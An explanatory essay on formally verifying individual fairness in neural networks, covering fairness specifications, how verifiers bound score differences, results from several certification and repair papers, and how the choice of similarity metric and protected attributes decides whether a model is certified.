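# Proving individual fairness: what it shows about formal guarantees for contested values

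## Individual fairness and what it means to prove it

Individual fairness is a standard for automated decisions under which people who are similar in the ways that matter to the decision should get similar treatment. Computer scientists have applied it to lending, hiring, college admissions and predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend. In all of these, a program turns a list of facts about a person, called features, into a score or a yes-or-no answer. Often the program is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable values that a training procedure has fitted to past cases. Nobody writes down the rule such a network follows, so people can't check its fairness by reading the rule.

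Since about 2020, researchers have proved that some machine learning models satisfy mathematical versions of individual fairness. *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2020) covers linear classifiers and a family of somewhat more complicated models, and *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to neural networks. Every such proof starts from a definition of "similar" that someone had to choose, and people disagree about the choice.

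### The parts of a formal guarantee

A formal guarantee consists of a model of the system, a mathematical statement called the specification, and a proof that the system satisfies it. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) describe the usual procedure, in which engineers give a program a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property they care about. The program reports whether the property holds, and may provide a certificate if it does. If the property fails, the program normally provides a counterexample, which is a concrete case of the failure.

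In a fairness proof, the model of the system is the trained network with its parameters fixed. The environment is represented only by a list of the values each feature may take. For instance, *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) lets weekly working hours run from 1 to 100 when it checks networks that predict income. A program called a verifier searches for the proof.

The proof covers a mathematical model of the network, which differs slightly from what runs on a server. Most verifiers model networks in exact real arithmetic, but computers round. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited such differences to build networks that behave well in theory but misbehave in one particular hardware and software environment. Every verifier they tested missed the problem. Ladner, Kaulen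 and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, tightened the contest's rules for checking counterexamples but still found no way to settle borderline cases independently of the machine. This is a real gap in the guarantee, but it is a technical problem that engineers can work on without agreeing about what fairness is.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a system that violates the specification. It is complete if it also certifies every system that satisfies the specification. John and colleagues also require a complete verifier to always stop with either a proof or a valid counterexample. Most designers keep soundness and give up completeness, because exact answers take a lot of computation. John and colleagues show that the fairness question is NP-hard (no known method solves every case efficiently) even when the model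 is a polynomial of degree two.

A sound but incomplete verifier can therefore also return "undecided", either because it ran out of time or because its estimates of the network's output were too coarse to settle the matter. An undecided result is not even weak evidence that the network is fair or unfair. Some tools split the space of possible people into regions and report on each. An undecided region, as *FairQuant* (2024) defines it, may hold some people whom the network treats fairly and others whom it doesn't. The competition's scoring reflects how seriously the field takes soundness. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer, such as a false certificate, loses 150.

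### Some people, or all possible people

The obvious alternative to a proof is testing, which could mean taking a few thousand applicants, changing each one's recorded race or sex, running the network again and counting how often the decision changes. Several tools automate this and use clever searches to find bad cases. Finding a bad case is conclusive, but finding none is much less informative. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* takes its title from a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra that makes this point. The essay adds that testing is a proof if there are few enough possible inputs to try them all. This is rarely true of personal data. Ten features with ten possible values each give ten billion different profiles, and a feature that can vary continuously, such as income, makes the number infinite. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural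 Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of methods that repair unfair networks using sampled pairs of similar people, because the network may still treat pairs outside the sample unfairly.

A proof can cover all the profiles at once, including ones that no real person could have. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), the paper that introduced individual fairness, expressly applies its condition to real individuals rather than to every combination of features that a computer could encode. Verifiers usually check every combination, which includes teenagers with thirty years of work experience unless someone rules them out. A certificate over this larger set is stronger than the original idea requires, and a counterexample from it may describe a pair of people who could never exist.

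A global guarantee covers every pair of similar people in the whole input space, while a local guarantee covers only a given person and everyone similar to them. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) issue local certificates in *NNV3*. For two small networks trained on the standard Adult Census dataset to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, they certified 89% and 87% of the sampled people when only the sensitive attribute could change. When the other features could also change, by up to 0.10 on the tool's scale, the figures fell to 22% and 27%. People without a certificate were not necessarily treated unfairly, but there is no proof that they were treated fairly. There is also no proof for anyone outside the sample, and Benussi and colleagues object to an earlier local method for this reason.

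Global proofs are harder because neither person's features are fixed, so the verifier has to analyze two copies of the network together. Until 2026, the file format that the verification competition uses could not express a property involving several runs of one network.

### Similar treatment as an inequality

Dwork and colleagues turned "treat similar people similarly" into one line:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y), for every two individuals x and y.

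Here M is the decision procedure. It gives each person a set of chances, such as a 90% chance of admission and a 10% chance of rejection, and Mx stands for the chances that person x gets. D measures how far apart two people's chances are. One of the measures that Dwork and colleagues use is half the sum of the differences over all outcomes, which for a yes-or-no decision is the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. The similarity metric, d, gives the distance between two people for the purpose of this one decision. The formula means that the difference in how the system treats two people may never exceed the difference between the people. This is a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how fast an output may change as the input changes.

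In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021), the philosopher Will Fleisher describes two college applicants from the same high school with similar grades and test scores. One has a less wealthy family. The metric ignores family wealth, so it puts the applicants only 0.01 apart. The admissions algorithm gives the richer applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the poorer one 0.7, perhaps because it learned from past admissions in which money counted. These chances differ by 0.2, which is more than 0.01, so the condition fails. If the richer applicant's chance stayed at 0.9, the poorer one would need a chance of at least 0.89 for the condition to hold.

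The inequality limits only differences in treatment. Dwork and colleagues note that a procedure that gives everybody identical chances always satisfies it. They therefore treat fairness as a constraint, and the decision-maker picks the procedure that best serves its own purposes from those that satisfy the condition. They say that obtaining the metric is one of the hardest parts of their framework. They assume that it will be public and open to revision, and expect that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it.

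### The versions that verifiers check

Verifiers rarely work with the inequality in this form. John and colleagues replaced it with two thresholds, and Benussi and colleagues proved the resulting property for neural networks. With f(x) for the score that the network gives to x, the requirement is that

whenever d(x, y) ≤ ε, |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ δ.

ε is how close two people must be to count as similar, and δ is how far apart the scores of two similar people may be. If ε is 0.05, Fleisher's two applicants are a counterexample when δ is 0.1 but not when δ is 0.25.

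Benussi and colleagues describe the ε-δ version as a slight variation on the Lipschitz condition. For yes-or-no decisions, the Lipschitz condition implies the ε-δ version for every ε, with δ equal to ε, because any two people within ε of each other have scores within ε of each other. A single ε-δ certificate is weaker. It allows scores to differ by δ even for two people who are identical under the metric, and it does not directly limit the difference in scores between people further apart than ε.

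The other common version, attribute-flip fairness, has no degrees of similarity. Two people count as similar only if they differ in protected attributes alone, meaning features such as race or sex that are not supposed to affect the decision. The network must then give both the same decision. In Biswas and Rajan's example, two people have the same occupation, age and marital status but different races. If the network predicts a high income for one and a low income for the other, the pair is a counterexample. John and colleagues point out that their own scheme, which sets a separate threshold for each feature, includes this version as the case where protected attributes can vary without limit and the others can't vary at all. Attribute-flip fairness is also the original Lipschitz condition with about the coarsest metric possible, where d is 0 for people who differ only in protected attributes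 and 1 for everyone else. Chances can never differ by more than 1, so the inequality constrains only the pairs at distance 0.

It remains a standard working definition. Ma and colleagues use it in 2026, along with a relaxed form, also in Biswas and Rajan, that lets the unprotected features differ slightly too. (The names vary. Tumlin and colleagues call the plain attribute flip "counterfactual fairness", a term that elsewhere means a definition built on a causal model.)

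The relaxed form is demanding if the guarantee is global and the output is yes or no. Suppose an age difference of up to five years counts as small, as Biswas and Rajan suggest it might. A certified network must then make the same decision for a 30-year-old and a 35-year-old who are otherwise alike, likewise for the 35-year-old and a 40-year-old, and so on through the whole range. So age on its own can never change a decision. The original condition does let age affect the outcome, because it applies to the probability of a decision, which can shift a little with each year.

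All of these differ from group fairness, the more widely used approach, which compares statistics across groups. A typical criterion is that a tool for predicting reoffending should wrongly flag equal proportions of people of different races. Such criteria concern averages, which can hide unfair treatment of individuals. Fleisher repeats an example in which a college vets majority applicants carefully but admits a proportionate number of minority applicants at random. The admission rates match, but the strongest minority applicants have good reason to complain. Several of the most attractive group criteria also conflict, so in general no system can satisfy them all. Individual fairness is a natural target for a verifier because it is a worst-case standard, which a system fails if it treats even one pair of similar people too differently.

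### Specifications that depend on disputed values

Formal proof became known for verifying uncontested properties. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the program Astrée proved in November 2003 that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of code, contains no run-time errors such as division by zero. The specification came largely from the international standard for the C programming language. People may dispute whether the proof is correct or worth its cost, but they agree that flight software should not divide by zero.

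A specification is value-laden if its content depends on moral or political judgements that people dispute. In Fleisher's admissions case, for example, the distance of 0.01 rests on the judgement that considering family wealth would be unfair. If someone thought wealth relevant and put the two applicants 0.25 apart, the same algorithm with the same scores would satisfy the condition for this pair. Attribute-flip fairness does not use such distances, but someone still has to decide which attributes are protected.

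The specification gap is the difference between the property that was proved and the value it was meant to express. Ordinary engineering has such gaps too. An aircraft can crash even if its software is proved never to divide by zero. *Sciduction* (2012) observes that in industrial practice, deciding when verification is finished often comes down to whether engineers have written enough properties, and the right ones. When a missing property causes a crash, the engineers will generally agree afterwards that it was missing. But two people can accept every step of the proof behind a fairness certificate and still disagree about whether the property it proves is fairness.

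Suppose a sound verifier proves that a lender's network never gives scores more than δ apart to two possible applicants who are similar under the metric. What can we conclude from this about whether the lender treats people fairly?

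## How a fairness proof is computed and what the proofs have found

What follows from such a certificate depends on what the verifier calculated before issuing it. Benussi and colleagues set the task up as a search for the worst case. Among all pairs of possible people whom the metric counts as similar, their program looks for the pair whose scores differ most:

δ_max = the largest value of |f(x) − f(y)|, over all x and y with d(x, y) ≤ ε.

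If δ_max is 0.03, the network satisfies the ε-δ specification for every δ of 0.03 or more and violates it for every smaller δ. The user must choose d and ε before the computation, but can compare δ_max with any δ afterwards.

Finding δ_max exactly is usually too hard, because the network is a complicated function and both people are unknown. The program therefore solves an easier problem, whose answer δ* can't be smaller than δ_max. If δ* is at most δ, so is δ_max, and the network satisfies the specification. Most of the clever steps in the method are there to keep δ* close to δ_max.

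### Replacing curves with straight lines

A neural network is made of units called neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through an activation function. Optimisation software handles the sums well because they are linear, but activation functions are not linear. The most common one, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and many networks use it as their last step so that the output is a probability.

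The program makes two copies of the network with the same weights, one for the unknown person x and one for the unknown person y. It works out a range for the sum at each neuron from the values the features may take. It cuts this range into short intervals and, in each one, bounds the activation function between two straight lines. Where the curve bends upwards, the line joining its two ends lies above it and the tangent at the midpoint lies below it. Where it bends downwards, the order is reversed. With 32 grid points, the error for a sigmoid is about 0.00001. ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so there is no error.

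The final sigmoid in a ReLU network still needs this treatment, because the same difference between two sums can produce very different gaps between their scores. Sums of 0 and 1 give scores of 0.50 and 0.73, while sums of 4 and 5 give 0.982 and 0.993.

Working out each neuron's range separately can introduce much larger errors than the straight lines do. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has two inputs, x₁ between 0 and 8 and x₂ between −1 and 1. One neuron computes x₁ + 6x₂, another computes x₁ − 6x₂, and both apply ReLU. The output is 1 minus a tenth of each result. Each neuron can reach 14, so considering them separately gives a lower bound of 1 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.8 for the output. But one neuron reaches 14 only when x₂ is 1 and the other only when x₂ is −1, so they can't both reach it at once, and the output's true minimum is −0.6.

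The difference between the true answer and the answer to the easier problem is called relaxation error. It can stop a verifier from certifying a network that satisfies the specification, but it can't lead to a false certificate as long as no simplification removes a possibility. Benussi and colleagues' program reduces this error by using the ranges only to place the grid. It keeps the equations that link the neurons to the inputs, and these rule out most impossible combinations.

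### The metric is one constraint among many

The condition d(x, y) ≤ ε has to become linear too. One of the metrics that Benussi and colleagues use is the Mahalanobis distance, a form of straight-line distance in which some directions count for more than others:

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ S (x − y)).

S is a matrix of weights. The differences that this metric allows between similar people fill an ellipsoid, which has a curved surface, so the program puts a box around it. We can write S as UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions (the eigenvectors of S) and Λ holds a weight Λᵢ ≥ 0 for each direction (the eigenvalues). Let w = Uᵀ(x − y), which is the difference between the two people along these directions. Then d(x, y) ≤ ε means that

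Λ₁w₁² + Λ₂w₂² + … + Λₙwₙ² ≤ ε².

None of these terms is negative, so no single term can exceed ε². Therefore Λᵢwᵢ² ≤ ε², and wherever Λᵢ is positive,

|wᵢ| ≤ ε/√Λᵢ.

These constraints are linear, and every pair of similar people satisfies them. (The paper's final displayed formula has ε² where its derivation has ε. With ε at 0.2 and Λᵢ at 1, a program that followed the misprint would use a box five times too narrow and would miss pairs that the metric counts as similar.) If Λᵢ is 0, wᵢ has no limit. The metric ignores that direction, so two people can be as far apart along it as the data allow and still count as similar.

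The box also contains pairs of people who are not similar. Suppose that 36 directions each have a weight of 1 and ε is 0.2. At a corner of the box, the two people differ by 0.2 in every direction, so the distance between them is 0.2 × √36 = 1.2, six times the intended limit. The program may report a large δ* because of a pair like this. A finer grid reduces the error from the activation functions but does not remove these pairs from the box.

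A different metric changes only this step. One alternative is the largest weighted difference between two people on any feature, and the similar pairs then already form a box. Another is the distance between a separate neural network's outputs for the two people. The program encodes that network in the same way as the one it is checking.

The judgement about who is similar enters the proof as one replaceable constraint, and the calculation doesn't test whether that judgement is good. If a metric weights race so heavily that any two people of different races are more than ε apart, the constraint excludes every such pair and the program never compares their scores. A lender's network could then give lower scores to one race and still get a certificate, without any mathematical error in the proof.

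### Bounds that hold at any time

The resulting problem is a mixed-integer linear program. The goal is to maximize a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. These variables indicate which interval each neuron's sum falls into.

Solvers usually solve such problems by branch and bound. They first let the 0-1 variables take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy but may give an answer that is too high. They then pick one variable, solve one version with it fixed at 0 and another with it fixed at 1, and keep splitting in this way. They drop any branch that can't beat the best solution found so far. Each step gives an upper and a lower bound on δ*, and the two converge if the solver runs for long enough. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

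A certificate needs only the upper bound. If that bound is 0.08 after three minutes, the network satisfies the specification for every δ of 0.08 or more, and the user can stop the computation. The lower bound is less useful because it comes from the simplified problem and may be based on two people who are not similar. To confirm a counterexample, someone has to check the distance between the two people and run both people's data through the real network.

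Benussi and colleagues tested this on four standard datasets, with networks of one to four layers and 8 to 64 neurons per layer. They varied ε from 0.01 to 0.25 and stopped the solver after 180 seconds. They also obtained usable bounds for networks with two layers of up to 2,048 neurons each. The bounds got looser as the networks grew, most likely because the solver ran out of time.

The certified differences were often large, even for networks trained without the protected attributes, so the researchers used the same solver to train fairer networks. For each person in the training data, the solver finds the similar person whose score differs most, and training penalises the difference. The researchers mainly compared their method with SenSR, an earlier method that also looks for badly treated similar people but isn't guaranteed to find the worst case. In networks with more than one hidden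 layer (a layer between input and output), the new method improved the certified bound by an average factor of 27,739.

That average is probably a poor guide to a typical network, since a few bounds very close to zero can make an average ratio enormous. In one network with 100 hidden neurons, trained on the Adult income dataset, the bound was 0.042 with SenSR and 0.00072 with the new method, which is still a big improvement, by a factor of 58. A network that gave everyone the same score would have an even lower bound. The main drawback of the new method is training time. The 100-neuron network took nine hours to train. A credit network with two layers of 16 neurons took 710 minutes, compared with 9 seconds for SenSR.

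### Searching for a counterexample region by region

Biswas and Rajan check attribute-flip fairness with another kind of solver, which checks whether any values satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. The conditions describe a violation, in which two possible people differ only in protected attributes but get opposite decisions. The solver searches for such a pair or a proof that none exists.

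The solver has two cases to consider for each ReLU neuron, depending on whether the neuron's sum is positive, so n neurons can produce 2ⁿ combinations. Biswas and Rajan gave an off-the-shelf solver 30 hours for each of 25 networks, and it settled only one of them.

The tool first divides possible people into regions, such as people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week. Within a small region, many neurons always output zero. The tool finds some of them by calculating the range of values each neuron can output, and others by using the solver to check one neuron at a time. Removing these neurons can't change any decision in the region, so this pruning is sound. In one region it removed 86% of the network. The solver then took about 21 seconds to find two 89-year-olds, both working 59 hours a week, who differed in one protected attribute and got different predictions.

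If the solver still fails within its time limit, the tool prunes neurons without proving that they are always inactive. It runs the network on 1,000 random inputs, finds the neurons that were never active, and removes those whose values are small compared with those of active neurons. A removed neuron might have been active for some other person, so any proof after this step covers only the pruned network. A lender who kept using the original would have no certificate for that region. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the pruned version instead, and they measured no loss of accuracy from pruning. But the tool prunes each region separately, so the lender would have to keep many versions and choose the right one for each applicant.

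The 25 networks had between 10 and 318 neurons. Most came from Kaggle, a website where people share data-science code, and the rest from earlier research. With half an hour for each network, the tool found counterexamples in 19 and left 6 undecided. It certified none, as Zhang and Sun (2025) point out in *Correct-By-Construction*. Biswas and Rajan say that 19 networks "were verified", but they mean only that the tool reached an answer, which was always that the network violates the specification. When they doubled the time limits and used smaller regions for the other six, the tool found violations in three more.

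One counterexample is enough to fail a network, so these totals hide large differences. Four of the half-hour runs went as follows.

| Network (protected attribute) | Neurons | Regions | Certified | Counterexample found | Undecided | Not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit (sex) | 24 | 201 | 199 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| German credit (sex) | 23 | 201 | 6 | 195 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank marketing (age) | 35 | 510 | 354 | 156 | 0 | 0 |
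| Adult income (race) | 145 | 16,000 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 15,986 |

The two German credit networks are almost the same size and both fail, but one fails in 2 regions and the other in 195, a difference a developer would want to know about. However, the network that fails in 2 regions has an accuracy of 70.67% on data in which about 70% of people belong to one class, so it may be giving nearly everybody the same answer.

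In *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification*, Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2022) calculate how much of the input space would get a different decision if the protected attribute changed. They can also weight each part of that space by how common people with those features are. This is more informative than a pass or a fail, but the computation required grows very quickly with the number of features. Their method divides each continuous feature into bins, and 11 features with ten bins each make 100 billion cells.

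### Networks that do get a certificate

Most of Biswas and Rajan's networks weren't trained to be fair, so it isn't very surprising that they failed. In *CertiFair*, Khedr and Shoukry (2022) trained networks with certification in mind, and some of them passed everywhere.

Khedr and Shoukry's verifier is sound and complete for ReLU networks. It combines two copies of the network into one larger network that takes a pair of people as its input. An extra output is 0 if the two decisions agree and 1 if they differ. The original network is fair if this output is never 1 for a similar pair. Existing verifiers can check this because it is a property of a single network. The one they chose starts with a rough linear approximation of each ReLU neuron and refines it until it can determine whether the property holds.

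The training method adds a penalty based on an upper bound on how far apart two scores can be. The certified share is the percentage of regions with a full proof, where a region is one combination of categorical features such as occupation and marital status. On Compas, a dataset about reoffending, this share was 47% after ordinary training and 100% with the penalty, while accuracy fell from 68.3% to 65.1%. On the Adult data, with numerical features also allowed to differ slightly, the certified share rose from 6.4% to 100% and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.3%. These networks had only two hidden layers of 20 neurons, but they were fully certified with a modest loss of accuracy.

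Results were worse on the Law School dataset under the same relaxed specification. The certified share rose from 7% to 52%, but accuracy fell from 87.6% to 79.9% and the share of people with a positive prediction fell from 21.5% to 9.1%. The penalty may be partly responsible, because the bound, as Khedr and Shoukry write it, drops the condition that the two people be similar and so pushes everyone's scores together.

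### Keeping a network fair while it learns

Zhang and Sun try to avoid verifying a trained network by starting with an untrained one, which has tiny random weights and is easy to prove fair. They used Biswas and Rajan's tool to certify starting networks for six datasets in 2 to 38 minutes each. Each network had 124 hidden neurons, and the proof for the Adult data network covered all 16,000 regions. That network's accuracy was about 75%, roughly the same as predicting a low income for everybody.

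Zhang and Sun then train the network using a method meant to preserve fairness. Before each calculation, the program sometimes replaces a person's recorded protected attribute with a random alternative. This is randomised response, a technique that survey researchers invented to protect people who answer sensitive questions. They choose the probability of replacement so that the attribute's influence on the relevant parts of the network should cancel out on average.

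Zhang and Sun's proof supports a weaker claim than the formal guarantee they present for the trained network. Their main theorem is that a fair network is "expected to be" fair after one update. The proof assumes that each update is small enough for a linear approximation to hold, and it covers the average update. Real updates use random samples, and Zhang and Sun show only that a large deviation from the average is unlikely if the samples are large enough. Attribute-flip fairness requires that no violating pair exist anywhere, and a result about averages doesn't rule one out after thousands of updates.

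A sound verifier would have settled the question for any finished networks small enough to check. Zhang and Sun considered this unnecessary and tested the networks on held-out data instead. Changing the protected attribute changed no decision in any of nine combinations of dataset and attribute. With ordinary training, changing a person's recorded gender had altered the prediction for about 74% of people in the Law School data. Average accuracy fell only from 80.8% to 80.2%, and training on the Adult data took about 2% longer than usual.

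The method also runs on much larger networks, including one with about 8.4 million parameters, but this is a training result and doesn't show that anyone can verify attribute-flip fairness at that size. The trained networks with complete certificates are still Khedr and Shoukry's, which have a few dozen hidden neurons. Benussi and colleagues prove a looser result, an upper bound on the score difference, for networks with up to about 4,000 neurons.

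### Repairing a network that has failed

Ma and colleagues start from a trained network that treats some people unfairly and change it until they can prove that it treats a chosen set of people fairly. They pick 100 people from the training data. For each one, they consider everybody who differs only in the protected attributes, or who also differs slightly in one other feature.

The repair first uses ordinary training to adjust every layer except the last, so that the last layer receives more similar inputs for similar people. A mixed-integer program then finds the smallest change to the last layer that guarantees the same decision for everyone within each of the 100 groups. The method avoids the relaxation error in the two-neuron example by tracking how each neuron depends on the inputs instead of using separate ranges. The program needs only one 0-1 variable per group regardless of network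 size, which should help with bigger networks. Repairs took 18 seconds on average.

Before repair, an average of 9.2% of the 100 people were in groups with inconsistent decisions. The proof shows that none were afterwards. The networks also improved for people outside the 100, but this was measured, not proved. Across the full datasets, the share of people whose decision depended on a protected attribute fell from 10.6% to 0.4%. Average accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points.

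Ma and colleagues ran four tools designed to search for unfair pairs, and these still found between 5% and 16% as many as in the original networks. Khedr and Shoukry had already found that a guarantee around known people may imply little about everyone else. In one of their networks, they certified the surroundings of every training example they checked but only 66% of the regions in the whole input space.

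### What is certain once a proof succeeds

Benussi and colleagues certified a bound of 0.0007221 for a network with 100 hidden neurons. If the verifier is sound and contains no bugs, no two possible people within ε of each other under the metric get scores that differ by more than that. This covers people who were not in the training data, and it stays true if the population changes, as long as everyone's features remain within the permitted ranges. The guarantee applies to one set of weights, so it no longer holds once the network is retrained.

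The proof covers scores, but a decision may depend on whether a score is above a threshold. Scores of 0.4998 and 0.5002 satisfy the bound, but with a threshold of 0.5, one person gets the loan and the other doesn't. Zhang and Sun found a similar problem when they used Benussi and colleagues' training method on credit data. Changing the recorded age altered the decision for 16.5% of the people they tested. An attribute-flip certificate rules out such changes, but it doesn't cover two people who also differ in income, even by a dollar.

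A certificate also holds for any smaller ε, any larger δ, and any metric under which no additional pairs count as similar. But a critic might think the metric should have ignored family wealth. More pairs would then count as similar, including rich and poor applicants with the same grades. The old certificate doesn't cover the added pairs, so someone has to run the verifier again with the critic's metric.

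## The judgements written into a fairness specification

A new metric can reverse the verdict on a system that hasn't changed at all. This is easiest to see with a score simple enough to check by hand. Suppose a lender computes

score = 0.5 × income + 0.4 × postcode affluence,

where both features run from 0 to 1. The formula ignores race, sex and every other kind of group membership. Suppose also that δ is 0.1, so the scores of similar applicants may differ by at most 0.1. The verdict then depends on who counts as similar.

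| Applicants count as similar if | Largest difference in score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| they differ only in group membership | 0 | Certified |
| their incomes are within 0.05 of each other | 0.425 | Refuted |
| their incomes and their postcodes' affluence are each within 0.05 | 0.045 | Certified |

If only income counts towards similarity, two similar applicants can have incomes 0.05 apart, which contributes 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 to the difference. One can also live in the poorest area and the other in the richest, which adds 0.4. If their postcodes must also be within 0.05, postcode adds at most 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. The arithmetic is indisputable, so any disagreement about the verdict is about whether a lender may treat people differently because of where they live.

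### Which attributes are protected

The largest difference is 0 only because postcode isn't on the list of protected attributes. If a regulator added it because postcodes often indicate race, two applicants with the same income but different postcodes would count as similar, and the largest difference would rise to 0.4.

Researchers choose different attributes to protect in the same data. In the Adult income data, Benussi and colleagues protect sex and race, while Ma and colleagues also protect age. Biswas and Rajan protect age in their bank marketing networks but use it as their example of an ordinary feature when they explain the relaxed definition. The choice can change the results a lot. Before repair, Ma and colleagues' network for the Compas reoffending dataset made inconsistent decisions for 5% of the 100 sampled people when gender was protected, 9% when race was protected and 42%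 when age was protected. Someone who thinks youth is a legitimate predictor of reoffending may not consider the 42% unfair.

What a specification protects also depends on how the dataset codes each attribute. In the German credit data, the column that Benussi and colleagues protect combines sex with marital status, so they can't protect one without the other. In their crime data, the protected attributes are the percentages of residents who belong to four racial groups. Each record describes a community, so a certificate there concerns similar communities rather than similar people. It is also possible to mistake one column for another, and a proof about the wrong column would still be mathematically valid. In Biswas and Rajan's counterexample of two 89-year-olds, the text describes a difference in race, but in the dataset's usual column order the two records differ in the entry for sex.

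When a specification protects several attributes, whoever writes it has to decide whether to compare similar people who differ in any of those attributes or only those who differ in all of them. Ma and colleagues compare people who differ in at least one. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, give a formula that compares only people who differ in every one. This doesn't affect their experiments, which protect one attribute at a time. But if the formula protected both race and sex, and the data recorded two of each, a network could approve white men and Black women while refusing white women and Black men whose records were otherwise identical. The network would still satisfy the formula, which never compares people who differ only in race or only in sex.

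### Passing by deleting the protected attribute

The lender's score passes the attribute-flip test trivially, because group membership isn't one of its inputs. Any network without protected inputs passes for the same reason, whatever it does with the other features, so proving it doesn't require a verifier.

The other features may still carry the same information. *FairLay-ML* (Yu, Carreon and colleagues, 2024), which presents a tool for finding fairness bugs, points out that algorithms have often ended up using postcodes as a stand-in for race. The entries "husband" and "wife" can likewise stand in for sex. Dwork and colleagues call such stand-ins redundant encodings. They want their condition to rule out redlining, in which a lender avoids a racial group by avoiding the areas where its members live. Whether it does depends on the metric. The lender's score fails by a wide margin if the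 metric ignores postcode, but if the metric counts postcode as a legitimate difference, the score passes and the redlining can continue.

Benussi and colleagues removed the protected columns before training the networks for their main certification experiments, so all of these networks pass the attribute-flip test automatically. But under the metrics they used, the certified bound on the difference in scores was above 0.5 for every network once ε reached 0.25.

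Benussi and colleagues' bound comes from the relaxed problem, so their result shows only that they could not certify these networks for any δ up to 0.5. They did not find similar people whom the networks treat that differently. They describe the result in terms of a cut-off of 0.5 separating two people's scores, which must happen if two scores between 0 and 1 really differ by more than 0.5.

It is also unclear how much of the bound relates to sex or race. One metric ignores the protected columns and lets every other feature differ by up to ε. With ε at 0.25, this rule allows the loan scores of similar applicants to differ by 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, simply because income and postcode affect the score. Another metric targets stand-ins for the protected attribute more directly by ignoring the combinations of features that best predict it.

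### Which features count, and for how much

There are many positions between ignoring postcode and counting it as much as income. Let w be the weight of postcode relative to income, so that similar applicants may have incomes 0.05 apart and postcodes 0.05/w apart. The largest difference in score is then

0.025 + 0.02/w.

This is about 0.092 when w is 0.3, so the score passes, but 0.105 when w is 0.25, so it fails. The certificate therefore depends on whether postcode should count for 30% or 25% as much as income, and hardly anyone has a considered opinion about that.

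Someone also has to decide how to combine the differences, because the weights alone don't determine the metric. If the gaps in income and postcode must total at most 0.05, rather than each being at most 0.05, the largest difference in score falls from 0.045 to 0.025.

Categories need a separate rule, since there is no obvious distance between two occupations. Athavale and colleagues set the distance between any two different categories at 1 and count people as similar only if the distance is at most 0.5. A nurse is therefore no closer to a midwife than to a farmer, and neither pair ever counts as similar. In one of their checks, Biswas and Rajan instead ignored differences in marital status when deciding who counted as similar.

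Some people also think that the same facts should count differently for different groups. Dwork and colleagues describe one view behind affirmative action, that the usual measures miss potential people couldn't develop because of unequal access to resources. On this view, the metric should treat the strongest members of a disadvantaged group as similar to the strongest members of other groups, even if their records differ.

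Suppose a regulator agrees and adds 0.2 to one group's incomes before comparing applicants. A member of that group with an income of 0.4 now counts as similar to an outsider with an income of 0.65. The lender's formula puts them 0.125 apart, or 0.145 if their postcodes also differ by 0.05. So the lender fails because its formula ignores group membership, which is also why it passed the attribute-flip test.

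### How close is close enough

The threshold ε has no meaning until someone chooses the units. If the lender's income scale runs from zero to $200,000, an ε of 0.05 is $10,000. If the scale runs to $1 million to include a few rich applicants, the same ε is $50,000. With a fixed ε, a $10,000 difference also counts the same for someone who earns $20,000 as for someone who earns $150,000, which is an odd assumption for a lender.

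When income and postcode count equally, the largest difference in the loan score is 0.9ε. With δ at 0.1, the score passes when ε is 0.11 and fails when ε is 0.12.

Researchers' choices for the permitted difference in outputs also vary widely. *SMiLE* (2025), which presents a method for building such guarantees into networks, limits the difference in a network's raw output, before any conversion to a probability. The experiments use limits from 0.2 to 1 for the Compas data, 1 to 5 for the law school data and 0.02 to 0.1 for the crime data. If a sigmoid converts the output to a probability, two outputs that differ by 5 can become probabilities of 0.08 and 0.92, so the loosest limit rules out very little. These limits look like settings for comparing training methods, so it would be a mistake to read them as views on how much unequal treatment is acceptable.

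Benussi and colleagues avoid part of the problem by reporting their bound for a range of ε values. This is more informative than a single verdict, but a regulator deciding whether to approve or ban a network would still have to pick a point on the resulting curve.

### People who could not exist

A proof holds only within a stated domain. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives as examples the neighbourhood of one person, a list of feasible inputs and a model of how the data arise. The usual domain is every combination of features, which amounts to between 9.2 million and 4.13 × 10¹⁵ possible records in the datasets that *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) covers. The larger number is about half a million records for every person alive, so almost none of those records describe a real person.

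Many of the records are also impossible. The Adult data contain each person's education twice, as a category and as a number, and Biswas and Rajan's search regions let the two vary independently. In the loan example, the verifier may return an applicant with almost no income who lives in the richest postcode. Suppose that income and postcode affluence never differ by more than 0.3 for real applicants. If only income counts towards similarity, excluding applicants who break this limit reduces the largest difference in score from 0.425 to 0.285, but the lender still fails.

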